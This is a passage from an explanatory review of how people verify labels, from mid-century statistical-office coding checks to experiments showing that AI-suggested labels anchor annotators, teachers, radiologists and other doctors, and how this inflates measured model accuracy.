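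A majority can also be wrong. Lyberg repeats Kenneth Harris's 1974 example, in which coders must enter 111 for diagnosis X, but a later instruction changes this to 123 if diagnosis Y is also listed. Two coders who stop reading after the first instruction will outvote a colleague who follows both, and the office will count her correct code as an error.

Harris's *An Overview of the Quality Control Program* reports that, in the death-certificate data, a code chosen by all three coders was right 98.5% of the time, while a code chosen by only two was right just under 80% of the time. The vote was divided in about 9% of cases. The mix of coders also mattered. Harris and French classed a coder as "poor" if a significant share of her batches had failed the office's 5% limit on errors. The blind expert agreed only with the outvoted coder in 61 of 223 cases (27%) when two poor coders outvoted a good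 one, but in only 9% of cases when two good coders outvoted a poor one.

Wrong majorities help explain why three-way coding gave an error rate of 3.75% instead of 4.27%. When two coders outvote a colleague who was right, the office counts one error against the colleague and none against the two, although each of them made one. Harris and French calculated that these cases lowered the measured error rate by about 0.4 percentage points for good coders and about 0.8 for poor coders.

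Using an expert doesn't fully solve the problem. Lyberg writes that complex coding has no experts in the strict sense of people who are always right, and gives examples in which a single coder changed more than 10% of the codes when given the same items again. Statistical offices also trained and tested coders on master sets, which are collections of items with known codes, but someone had to decide those codes too.

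### Why the offices changed their methods

Harris explains how missed errors affect the decision to accept or reject a whole batch. Suppose the office inspects 90 codes and accepts the batch if it finds no more than seven errors. A batch in which 14% of codes are wrong should nearly always fail. If the inspectors catch every error, it passes about 5% of the time. If they miss half, it passes about 71% of the time, because it looks to them like a batch with 7% errors. The misses matter only when the coding is bad, which is when the office most needs the inspection. At error rates up to 4%, missing half of the errors does almost no harm, since the batch would nearly always pass anyway.

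By the time Lyberg wrote in 1986, independent verification had more or less replaced shown-label review at Statistics Sweden. The US health-statistics office introduced three-way independent coding for the deaths of 1970. In 1982 it switched to two independent coders, with a third person to resolve disagreements. Harris estimated that the two coders would settle more than 93% of codes without the third person. This change and smaller samples together cut the yearly staff time for checking three medical coding operations by 75%. The smaller samples also made the checks less sensitive. A batch with 10% errors had almost no chance of passing before the change and about a 30% chance afterwards.

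Harris writes that review in which reviewers see the existing label is more effective for items that need little judgment, such as sex, age and place of birth. This fits the Swedish results, in which review removed a larger share of the errors in the easy variable than in industry. So a developer might let reviewers see the AI label for the language of a text but hide it when they judge whether the text is harmful.

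### From clerks to AI labelers

The production coders in these comparisons were human, so trust in machines can't explain why reviewers missed their errors. Reviewers left colleagues' wrong codes in place when that was less work than changing them. Accepting a label is often less work for reviewers of AI labels too, and they would probably miss errors for the same reason even if they had no special trust in the machine. We can't learn from the old studies whether knowing that a label came from a machine makes reviewers more or less willing to accept it.

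The offices did use some machine coding. For a 1978 survey of household spending, a Swedish program looked up purchases in a dictionary and coded 65% of them, with an error rate below 1%. People coded the rest. In the US, a program chose the underlying cause of death on about 95% of certificates. The US office didn't routinely verify the results because it had tested the process and considered it accurate enough. These programs followed fixed rules and, unlike an AI labeler, didn't write a rationale that could persuade a reviewer.

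The finding about shared errors is harder to apply to AI labels. Two clerks trained on the same manual could misread a certificate in the same way, while a model and a person may share fewer errors, or different ones. They are still likely to share some when the instructions are at fault. In a study of industry codes in the Swedish labor force survey, only about 24% of the errors were entirely the coder's own, and most came from the list of codes or the coders' aids. A vague definition of "harmful" could mislead both an AI labeler and a person who relabels without seeing the AI's label, and their agreement would hide the error. Statistics Sweden dealt with part of its problem by merging occupations that the answers on the forms couldn't separate, such as chemists and physicists. Its occupation error rate fell from 13.5% in the 1970 census to almost 8% in 1975, though the later census also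 had fewer variables to code.

When the goal is to correct data, Lyberg's argument for putting the better coders first would support having an accurate AI model label everything and people review the labels, if reviewers removed as large a share of an accurate model's errors as of a weak one's. They may remove a smaller share, because an accurate model may leave mainly errors that are hard to spot and reviewers may check it less closely when it is usually right. If people remove half of the errors from a model that is wrong 20% of the time but only a tenth from one that is wrong 10% of the time, the final error rates are 10% and 9%, and most of the better model's advantage is gone.

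## Experiments comparing labels made with and without AI suggestions

To measure how much suggested labels influence people, researchers ask two comparable groups to label the same items, one with a machine's suggestions on the screen and one without. Suppose the unaided group matches the machine's labels 60% of the time and the aided group 80%. If the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, the suggestions are the only likely cause of the 20-point difference. An ordinary audit, in which every reviewer sees the suggestions, would have produced only the 80% figure.

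Some researchers instead compare each person's answers before and after seeing the AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI-assisted pathology, participants made one estimate alone and another after seeing an AI prediction. The researchers defined anchoring as a systematic shift toward the prediction. They counted automation bias only when a participant changed a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing a wrong prediction. The distinction matters because a shift toward the AI's labels can make the final labels better or worse.

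### Correcting the output of grammar software

Annotators for the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with its grammar marked up, corrected the output of a program that tags each word as a noun, a verb and so on. In 1993, Mitchell Marcus and colleagues reported that correcting tags was much faster than tagging from scratch and gave better results. Annotators agreed with each other on 96.5% of words when correcting and 92.8% when tagging from scratch, though shared suggestions raise agreement even when they are wrong. Projects for German, French, Arabic and other languages later used automatic tools in the same way.

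Fort and Sagot (2010), in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, had people re-annotate parts of the Penn Treebank, both from scratch and with various kinds of automatic tags. They confirmed that the tags improved quality and found that even a fairly inaccurate tagger helped people work faster. They also warned that the tags introduced biases.

In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) measured such a bias and its effect on the software's scores. Five MIT students, all with months of practice, annotated 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each word, they gave the part of speech, the word it depends on, and the type of dependency. In "she reads books", for example, "books" depends on "reads" as its object.

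The researchers drew the students' roles at random for every sentence:

- One student annotated the sentence from scratch, and a second corrected the result.
- A third corrected the output of a program called the Turbo parser.
- A fourth corrected the output of another program, the RBG parser.
- The fifth later judged the finished versions.

The students who made corrections didn't know whether a person or a program had produced the labels. They also had to delete a mark on each line to approve it, which made it harder to approve a line by overlooking it.

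Each sentence now had three corrected versions, any of which could have served as a gold standard, the set of labels that developers treat as correct. Each score below is the share of words for which a parser's dependency and its type both matched the gold standard.

| Gold standard | Turbo parser's score | RBG parser's score |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected human annotation | 82.29% | 82.05% |
| Corrected Turbo output | 89.16% | 84.86% |
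| Corrected RBG output | 84.42% | 87.87% |

The two parsers score about equally on the human-based standard, but each clearly outscores the other on the standard built from its own output. A developer who had built the standard from Turbo's output would have concluded that Turbo was more than four points better. Each parser also scored about 2.5 points higher on the other parser's standard than on the human-based one, probably because the parsers share some tendencies that the students left uncorrected.

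The effect was stronger for parts of speech. When annotators made the gold standard by correcting a tagger's own output, the tagger's measured errors fell by about 49%, which corresponds to a copying rate of about one half in the copying model described earlier. For dependencies and their types, measured errors fell by about 36%. Annotators made the human-based standard by correcting a colleague's labels, so the experiment compares starting from a machine's labels with starting from a person's. It doesn't show what fully blind labels would have looked like.

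Berzak and colleagues also had pairs of students independently annotate 300 sentences from the Penn Treebank's standard test section. After other students reviewed each annotation, the paired annotations agreed on only 95.65% of tags, while taggers had long scored above 97% on that section. A tagger can match a gold standard more closely than people match each other because it has learned the standard's conventions in training. Taggers may also score higher because the standard began as corrected tagger output.

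### Finding themes in conversations

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how suggestions from language models affect labeling on a much more subjective task. Crowdworkers read excerpts from recorded community conversations, 200 from New York about health decisions during the Covid-19 pandemic and 200 from Boston about problems in the city. Five people labeled each excerpt in each version of the experiment, ticking every theme that applied from a list of 20 for New York and 41 for Boston.

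In the main experiment, on the New York quotes, one group saw no suggestions and three groups saw GPT-4's labels in different formats:

- a line of text headed "Suggested tags"
- the same line headed "Suggested tags from AI"
- labels already highlighted in the list of themes

Another group saw suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and two groups labeled the Boston quotes, one with GPT-4's suggestions and one without. The preprint, which is the source of the figures below, reports 410 annotators. Schroeder and colleagues' abstract in the conference proceedings gives 350, which would match seven groups of 50.

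For each quote, the researchers calculated the share of GPT-4's labels that the annotators had also chosen. The result depends on how many of the five annotators had to choose a label for it to count.

| Annotators who had to choose the label | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

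Of the three formats, highlighting the labels in advance produced the highest rate of unanimous agreement, at 38%. Telling annotators that the tags came from an AI seems to have made little difference, since the majority adopted at least 81% of GPT-4's labels in every format. This fits the finding that clerks also accepted wrong codes from colleagues. However, the annotators who weren't told the source may have guessed that it was an AI.

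Schroeder and colleagues then used the reviewed labels to grade the models, as a developer might. They calculated F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are right) and recall (the share of the right labels that the model finds). GPT-4 averaged 0.47 when a majority vote of unaided reviewers decided which labels were right, and 0.79 when the reviewers had seen GPT-4's suggestions as plain text. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. The gain varied widely between themes. GPT-4's score for trust in community organizations rose from 0.28 to 0.82, while its score for discussion of life after the pandemic stayed at 0.81.

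The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show about New Yorkers. Without suggestions, the majority found 4 quotes in which a speaker based a health decision on data, making this the rarest of three personal motives. With text suggestions, the majority found 19, which tied this motive for second. A health department that relied on the second count could plan a different vaccine campaign, even though people had reviewed every label.

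The researchers had expected suggestions to save time, but the aided annotators were no faster. Those who saw GPT-4's suggestions averaged 66 to 79 seconds per New York quote, compared with 54 seconds for the unaided group. But the aided groups also had to rate the suggestions for each quote, so we can't tell how long the labeling itself took. They reported more confidence in their work and a better understanding of the task. They failed easy comprehension questions about as often as the unaided group, so they were probably still reading the quotes.

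### Experts and trained annotators

Crowdworkers might be more easily swayed by suggestions than subject experts. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) tested four policy experts on transcripts of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert assigned topics to the paragraphs of one transcript without help and to those of another with GPT-4's suggestions. The researchers rotated the transcripts so that each was labeled both ways.

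The experts' agreement with GPT-4, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 43.9% without suggestions and 71.5% with them. Measured against the experts' labels, GPT-4's precision rose from 44.0% to 71.4% and its recall from 57.7% to 79.5%. Under the copying model, the experts' copying rate would be about one half.

The experts differed widely, though. One expert's agreement rose from 29.0% to 84.4%, but another's rose only from 59.6% to 62.2%, and each figure also depends on which transcript the expert had. Choi and colleagues report a very small p-value, but their test treats paragraphs as the data points, and there were only four experts. The experiment shows that suggestions can sway experts but gives little idea of how much they would sway others.

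These experts averaged 225 words a minute with suggestions and 96 without. The averages leave out one expert who was interrupted, and they depend heavily on another, who went from 87 words a minute to 330. That expert's agreement with GPT-4 had barely changed, so a reviewer can work much faster with suggestions without agreeing much more with the model.

Suggestions also narrowed what the experts looked for. In an earlier stage, two experts drew up topic lists without suggestions and two started from GPT-4's list of 22 topics. The unaided pair ended with 27 topics between them and the aided pair with 12, most of which came from GPT-4. All four then met and agreed on a final list of 20, including five topics that GPT-4 had missed. One was policing and surveillance, which the experts defended firmly even though it came up in few passages.

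Belcavello, Matos and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting*, found much less passive acceptance. Five trained annotators labeled sentences from Brazilian television news with the scenes that words evoke, such as buying or moving. They labeled one set of sentences from scratch and corrected a program's labels on another. They accepted only 6.6% of the program's annotations unchanged, deleted about 20%, and edited most of the rest. The program had supplied only 34% of the elements that the guidelines required, so most of its annotations were visibly unfinished. An AI labeler that always returns a complete, plausible answer gives people less reason to edit.

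The annotators used more distinct scene types per document when they started from the program's output (81 compared with 68). Belcavello and colleagues take this as a sign that suggestions can widen people's choices. But the annotators also annotated more sentences that way, and the number of scene types per sentence hardly changed (3.74 compared with 3.80). On the researchers' measure of similarity, the corrected annotations were slightly closer to the program's raw output (0.78) than to the unaided human annotations (0.75). Starting from the program's output saved the annotators about two of the fifteen minutes they otherwise spent on each sentence. The annotators were co-authors of the paper, so they may have corrected the output more carefully than ordinary annotators would.

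Newer models may save more time. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026), annotation time fell by about 65% when the model R1 tagged the transcripts before people verified them. R1's agreement with human annotators was 0.794, close to the 0.872 between humans. A large saving could mean that the suggestions were good, that people checked them lightly, or both. No one seems to have repeated Schroeder and colleagues' full comparison using experts or a model released in 2026.

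### Whether the suggestions made the labels better

All of these shifts could also have occurred because the suggestions helped, as mentioned earlier, by drawing attention to something people had overlooked. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labeled what short texts reveal about the speaker, a language model found several examples that people had missed. One was an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggests that the speaker is vegetarian. Annotators saw the model's labels only after making their own first judgments, so they could benefit from what the model found without being influenced from the start.

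If GPT-4's suggestions mostly reminded people of themes they had overlooked, then 0.79 is closer to its true quality than 0.47, and the unaided crowd's labels were a poor standard. Schroeder and colleagues can't tell from their data whether this happened, because nobody knows which themes a quote really contains. They treat the majority label of five unaided people as ground truth, but five other people might have chosen different themes. Community workers had labeled quotes from the New York conversations when they created the list of themes. Comparing both crowds' labels with theirs would be a partial test, though it would show only which crowd was closer to the community workers' understanding of the themes.

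Whether an AI suggestion counts as a correction or a mistake can depend on which expert the researcher asks, particularly on texts that language models label differently. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared experts' labels on texts that several language models had already labeled. Experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where the models largely agreed, but 60% of the time on texts where the models disagreed.

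*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows how much results can depend on the standard used to judge labels, even in medicine. Fifty-one high-school students in Hungary looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once alone and once with an AI classifier, in sessions four weeks apart. The classifier was trained on labels from a public image repository, and the researchers chose images on which it matched those labels 70% of the time. In the AI session, students answered on their own, saw the classifier's answer, and then gave a final answer.

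The students' accuracy against the repository's labels rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with AI, which was statistically significant. The researchers then asked a radiologist and two trainee radiologists to grade the images without seeing any earlier labels. This panel judged 23 of the 50 images to be indeterminate. On the other 27, the students' accuracy against the panel's grades rose only from 78.4% to 80.8% with AI, which was not significant in the main analysis.

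Most of the original gain had come from the indeterminate images. Judged by the repository's labels, students changed 184 answers from wrong to right and 59 from right to wrong after seeing the classifier's answer, a net gain of 125. Of that net gain, 90 came from images that the panel couldn't classify. On those images the classifier had moved students toward the repository's convention, which may not be correct. The panel could also be wrong, since its members often chose different grades before they discussed the images. Baltay and colleagues therefore conclude only that the apparent benefit depends on the standard used, and don't claim that theirs is the correct one.

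Grammar annotation offers a better test because it has detailed written rules. If the parsers' suggestions had always led the students to the correct analysis, the two parser-based gold standards would have been identical, and neither parser would have scored better on the gold standard built from its own suggestions. But this advantage could also arise harmlessly if each parser corrected human slips only where the parser was right. To test this, Berzak and colleagues had the fifth student rank the competing analyses, without knowing their sources, wherever the three versions of a sentence differed.

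The judges preferred the human-based version to the corrected Turbo output in 62 to 64% of disputes, depending on the kind of label. They preferred it to the corrected RBG output in 57 to 61%, though the result for parts of speech was too close to 50% to be conclusive. The suggestions therefore fixed some human errors but introduced more. The judges' preference for the human-based version was strongest, at 74 to 85%, when a student had approved an analysis that only one of the parsers proposed. When both parsers had proposed the analysis, the judges were nearly evenly split.

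A slightly worse gold standard can considerably overstate a tool's accuracy. The judges' preferences on Turbo's part-of-speech tags imply a net loss of about 57 correct tags in almost 7,000 words, or 0.8%, but Turbo's measured accuracy rose by 2.3 points, from 95.3% to 97.6%.

Two students had worked on each human-based version and only one on each parser-based version, so some of the judges' preference for the human-based versions may reflect the extra student's work. In the 1993 experiments, which had no second round of human correction, corrected tagger output was better than tags made from scratch.

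As a compromise, Berzak and colleagues suggest that people review the labels on which several programs agree and make the rest from scratch. The high expert agreement on texts where language models agree is encouraging. But in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, Llama's labels matched GPT-4's better (an F1 of 0.62) than either model's matched the unaided crowd's. Two models can therefore agree on a theme that most people wouldn't have chosen.

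## Experiments in which the suggested label is wrong

When researchers show reviewers a label they already know is wrong, they can count how many reviewers accept it. They couldn't do this in most of the experiments above, because GPT-4's suggestions might have been better than the crowd's own labels.

Some reviewers who accept a wrong label might have made the same mistake without it, so measuring the label's influence requires a comparison group. The choice of that group limits what each experiment can show.

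### Checking an AI's emissions figures

Beck and colleagues had 2,784 crowdworkers check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each of ten screens showed a table and a claim about it, for example that the company's "Scope 3" emissions (indirect emissions other than those from the electricity it buys) were 533 tonnes in 2020. The workers marked each claim as correct or incorrect. The researchers had actually written the claims themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made on such tables. Experts had already established the correct values.

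The workers' success depended on the type of error. They caught 82% of misspelled numbers, such as those with a confused digit, and about 77% of values taken from a table cell for the wrong year or scope. They caught only 31% of values that broke the rules for what counts as a valid value, even though these rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. A reviewer can find the first two types by comparing the claim with the table, but has to understand the rules to find the third.

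Workers also rejected correct figures. The figure for the company BlackBerry was right, but 79% flagged it as wrong, because judging it correctly required knowing about two ways of accounting for purchased electricity. Every worker saw an AI suggestion, so we can't tell how much the suggestions contributed to either kind of mistake. Workers might have applied the definitions just as badly without them.

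Workers spent an average of 55 seconds on a screen whether or not they judged it correctly, so a developer could not have found the missed errors by looking for quick answers.

Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to reject a figure. Half of the workers only had to mark it as incorrect, while the others also had to type the correct value. Those who had to type made fewer corrections. They missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%.

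The gain in accuracy is possible because the two effects pull in opposite directions. The researchers scored the last seven figures, of which four were wrong and three were right, so

accuracy = (4 × catch rate + 3 × (1 − false-alarm rate)) / 7.

If the typing requirement lowered the catch rate by 3 points, the false-alarm rate would have had to fall by almost 9 points for accuracy to rise by 2. The BlackBerry figure left plenty of room for such a fall, because anyone who accepted it to avoid the effort of rejecting it was correct.

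The difference in accuracy disappeared in a regression that adjusted for the workers' age, sex, ethnicity, attitude to AI and time spent, but the drop in corrections remained. The adjustment isn't clearly better than the raw comparison, because typing a value takes time, so the requirement may have changed the time spent. Either way, the extra work made people more likely to accept what they saw, with little net effect on accuracy in this mix of right and wrong figures. These percentages come from the 2025 preprint. In the abstract of the version published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026, Beck and colleagues again report fewer corrections and more accepted errors, but make no claim about how the requirement affected accuracy.

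The researchers suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct those that the first group flags. Flagging a figure would then create no extra work for the first group.

Two other changes had no meaningful effect. One was a bonus of £0.75, on top of the basic £1.95, for the most accurate 10% of workers. Beck and colleagues think the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or that workers may already have been doing their best on a hard task that required them to understand the accounting rules.

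Beck and colleagues also varied workers' first impressions by making the first three figures all correct for some workers and all wrong for others. Earlier research suggested that this would matter. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues described algorithm aversion, the distrust of algorithms seen to err. In a 2021 experiment by Mahsan Nourani and colleagues, people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors. But Beck and colleagues' workers treated the remaining seven figures about the same whether the first three were correct or wrong. Since most of the remaining figures were wrong for everybody, a good first impression may not have lasted long. Three correct answers are also far fewer than a reviewer would see in an hour from an accurate AI labeler.

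Workers' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their demographics did. Some of them had completed a survey about AI and automation a week before the task. Skeptics caught more errors and were more accurate than workers with a more favorable view of AI, but they also rejected more correct figures. Workers who hadn't taken the survey performed much like those with a favorable view, so the reviewers a developer would ordinarily recruit from such a platform may tend to trust AI. Beck and colleagues point out that AI researchers tend to like AI, which could make them poor reviewers of their own systems. Attitudes couldn't be assigned at random, so another difference between the groups could explain the result.

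### The same wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

Clerks in statistical offices left colleagues' errors uncorrected, so some deference occurs even when no machine is involved. To isolate the effect of attributing a label to AI, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave teachers identical wrong grades and changed only who or what had supposedly assigned them (*Why do experts miss AI's errors?*).

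The 1,339 participants were working teachers in Greece. Each saw one student exercise in their own subject, a list marking each of the answer's five parts as correct or incorrect, and a grade of 5 out of 10, which they could revise. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI had. In some exercises, four parts were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and 5 was too harsh. In the others, the fair grade was 2, so 5 was too lenient.

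Goulas and colleagues measured the gap between each teacher's final grade and the fair one. After a harsh grade, this gap was 22% larger on average when the grade was attributed to an AI rather than a colleague. After a lenient grade, they found no statistically significant difference between the two sources.

The teachers had the evidence they needed on the same page, so a lack of information can't explain their extra deference to harsh AI grades. Some may have thought the one incorrect part deserved a larger deduction, but random assignment should have spread those teachers evenly between the AI and colleague groups.

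The reason harshness should make an AI more credible is less certain. Teachers rated the supposed grader on qualities such as fairness and competence, and those who considered a harsh AI capable and responsible tended to keep its grade. In the researchers' analysis, these two impressions explain over half of the effect. But the researchers didn't assign the impressions at random, so some teachers may have considered the AI capable because they had decided to keep its grade.

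Teachers deferred even though they had a low opinion of AI in general. Dolan (2026) reports in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* that they rated AI as less fair, competent and accountable than a colleague, and that most didn't want to use it. This is compatible with Beck and colleagues' finding that skeptics catch more errors, because a group can be skeptical on average and still give one kind of AI verdict too much credit. Beck and colleagues compared skeptical people with trusting people, whereas the Greek experiment compared the average teacher's response to two sources.

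Younger reviewers seemed more likely to accept the AI's errors in both experiments. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the teachers least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade were younger, had postgraduate degrees, or described themselves as confident with technology. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers under 35 missed more errors than older ones.

Schroeder and colleagues found that telling annotators that suggested themes came from an AI made little difference. This is compatible with the Greek result, because their suggestions were neither harsh nor lenient. If the Greek result applied to AI judges, reviewers would be slower to correct a score that was too low if it came from a machine than if it came from a person, but would treat scores that were too high the same way in both cases. However, each teacher revised only one grade, and someone who reviews hundreds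 of an AI's scores will learn more about the AI than whether it seems strict.

### Doctors and faulty advice

Doctors might be harder to mislead than crowdworkers, especially if they know that AI makes mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, describes a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical digest.

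Three other doctors, who didn't know each participant's group, scored the diagnostic reasoning. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with faulty advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only in the three of the six cases that contained them, they lowered scores in those cases by about 28 points.

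The paper attributes this loss to automation bias, but the comparison doesn't fully support that because both groups had AI advice. If unaided doctors would have scored 73%, for example, then good advice raised one group's score to 85% and faulty advice left the other's unchanged. The trial shows that the doctors' performance depended on the quality of the advice, but not how often they abandoned a correct diagnosis of their own.

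An experiment with 223 healthcare professionals, described in the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, provides better evidence of actual harm. Incorrect AI recommendations reduced their accuracy significantly below baseline. The review also reports that people defer more when an AI's output is harder to verify, which is consistent with Beck and colleagues' experiment, where participants caught few of the breaches of definitions.

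Professional experience gives some protection against automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

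| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well when the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to give the right rating. Similarly, if an AI labeler is usually right, its reviewers' overall scores will be a poor guide to who would notice its mistakes.

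The last column only approximates catch rates, because a radiologist could reject the suggested rating and still choose another wrong one. It also reflects skill as well as resistance to the AI, since less experienced radiologists might have rated these 12 mammograms poorly without any suggestion, particularly if the images were difficult.

Professional expertise doesn't always protect against automation bias. DHInsights, a health-technology outlet, reports on experiments by Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues in which doctors saw patients whom an AI had classified by their sensitivity to a treatment. In one, patients recovered equally often with and without the treatment, but the doctors didn't notice that it had no effect. Their results closely resembled those of lay people in an earlier study by the same researchers.

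Experience judging the same kind of item seems to help reviewers resist wrong suggestions. An experienced radiologist has an opinion about a mammogram that is strong enough to weigh against a suggestion, but familiarity with AI gives a teacher no extra reason to doubt a particular grade. This is a reason to choose people for a labeling audit who have labeled many similar items over people who know a lot about AI models.

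### People who trust the machine too little

In other experiments, people gave AI too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked online participants to classify statements as true or false. For each statement, participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true, could follow a link to a Google search, and gave their own estimate. They then learned the right answer.

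The researchers used calibrated probabilities, which means that of all statements to which the AI gave a 90% chance of being true, about 90% were true. This provides an exact test of whether people trust the AI enough. If x is the AI's probability, someone who always follows it will be right with probability

max{x, 1 − x}.

A person who simply follows the AI's prediction x will be correct max{x, 1 − x} of the time, which is 90% at x = 0.9 and 80% at x = 0.2, where the person answers "false". People who weigh their own knowledge correctly should do at least this well, since they can always ignore it and follow the AI. When the AI was confident, however, participants' actual accuracy, V(x), was significantly lower than max{x, 1 − x}, so they must have overruled the AI too often.

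Participants responded to the AI's probabilities about as much as they should have, but they were overconfident about their own information. For example, someone who vaguely remembered reading the opposite of a statement might treat the memory as strong evidence. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that errors in combining the two sources of information caused at least 7.7% of participants' wrong answers.

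Yet participants also made less effort when the AI was confident. The researchers tracked how long people spent on each statement, whether they opened the search link, and whether they reported using an outside source. The drop in effort only slightly reduced the quality of people's own information, but it shows that reviewers can overrule the AI too often even while checking less. Deference therefore can't be inferred from low effort, or careful checking from a willingness to disagree.

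Some of the same researchers found a related problem among professional radiologists. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues report that AI predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as statistically independent. When both read the same image, the same shadow can mislead both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated opinions. A reviewer who reaches the same label as an AI can likewise become more certain than the evidence justifies. An earlier version of the paper attributed the underweighting to too little confidence in the AI, whereas the fact-checkers were overconfident in themselves.

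Distrust of AI doesn't necessarily make people discount what it writes. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans messages about public policies, such as whether colleges should be allowed to pay student athletes. Messages labeled as AI-generated were as persuasive as those attributed to a human expert. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* that most participants believed the labels and that the messages shifted views by almost 10 percentage points on average. Reading an argument differs from checking a label, but the result is a reason to doubt that a notice saying "labeled by AI" would make reviewers more careful.

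### When deference is too much or too little

The right amount of deference depends on how often the machine is wrong, so these findings conflict less than they seem to. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so accepting all of them would have given an accuracy of 43%. In the GPT-4o experiment, accepting the model's answer when it was confident was better than what people did. The same reviewer could therefore appear to defer too much in the first experiment and too little in the second.

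In this example, two invented reviewers check binary labels, and rejecting a label reverses it. The trusting reviewer rejects 60% of wrong labels and 5% of correct ones, while the skeptical reviewer rejects 80% and 15%. The table shows the share of labels that are correct after each reviewer has finished.

| | 4 in 7 labels wrong at the start | 1 in 20 labels wrong at the start |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 43% | 95% |
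| Trusting reviewer | 75% | 93% |
| Skeptical reviewer | 82% | 85% |

The skeptic does better than the other reviewer when many labels are wrong and much worse when few are. They are equally accurate when a third of the labels are wrong. Skeptics' higher accuracy in Beck and colleagues' experiment may therefore not carry over to a batch from a good AI labeler, although they should still catch more of its errors. When one label in 20 is wrong, both reviewers introduce more errors than they correct.

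Judged by the quality of the final labels, people defer too much to the AI when the error is hard to verify, when rejecting a label takes extra work, or when they have little experience with the task. They defer too little when a reliable AI is confident and their own opinion is weak. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that it is best to accept the AI's confident answers automatically and send the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's probabilities for those uncertain cases added almost nothing. In the August 2026 version of the paper, they estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, people would still handle some statements but would barely improve on full automation.

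An audit instead aims to find the AI's errors, and a reviewer can miss them even by deferring exactly as much as they should. Suppose an AI labeler is right 95% of the time, a reviewer working alone is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the AI's record gives odds of 19 to 1 in favor of its label, and the reviewer's own judgment gives odds of 4 to 1 against it. Combined, the odds are 19 to 4 that the AI is right. A rational reviewer who knows these figures will therefore accept the AI's label every time. This produces the best possible final labels, but the audit reports no errors.

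If the same reviewer works blind, they will disagree with the AI on 23% of the labels, correctly on 4% and mistakenly on 19%. Most of their objections are wrong, so nobody should use them to correct the data directly. But a developer who knows that this reviewer catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of correct labels can use the earlier formula to calculate the AI's true error rate: (0.23 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 0.05, or 5%.

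## Experiments on visible reasons and fluent writing

Many AI labelers give a rationale with each label, and developers can choose whether reviewers see it. A rationale may lead a reviewer to the sentence that proves a label wrong, but it may also make a wrong label sound right, even if nobody meant it to mislead.

Researchers can find out which happens more by adding a third group to the usual comparison of people who work with and without the AI's labels. This group sees both the labels and the rationales, so the difference between it and the labels-only group is the effect of the rationales. The researchers then score each group separately on items the AI labeled correctly and items it labeled incorrectly.

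Reviewers' accuracy on correct labels and their accuracy on wrong labels need separate scores because average accuracy can rise while reviewers catch fewer errors. In this invented example, two groups check the same 100 labels, 20 of which are wrong.

| | Label only | Label and rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted (of 80) | 68 | 76 |
| Wrong labels caught (of 20) | 12 | 8 |
| Correct judgments (of 100) | 80 | 84 |

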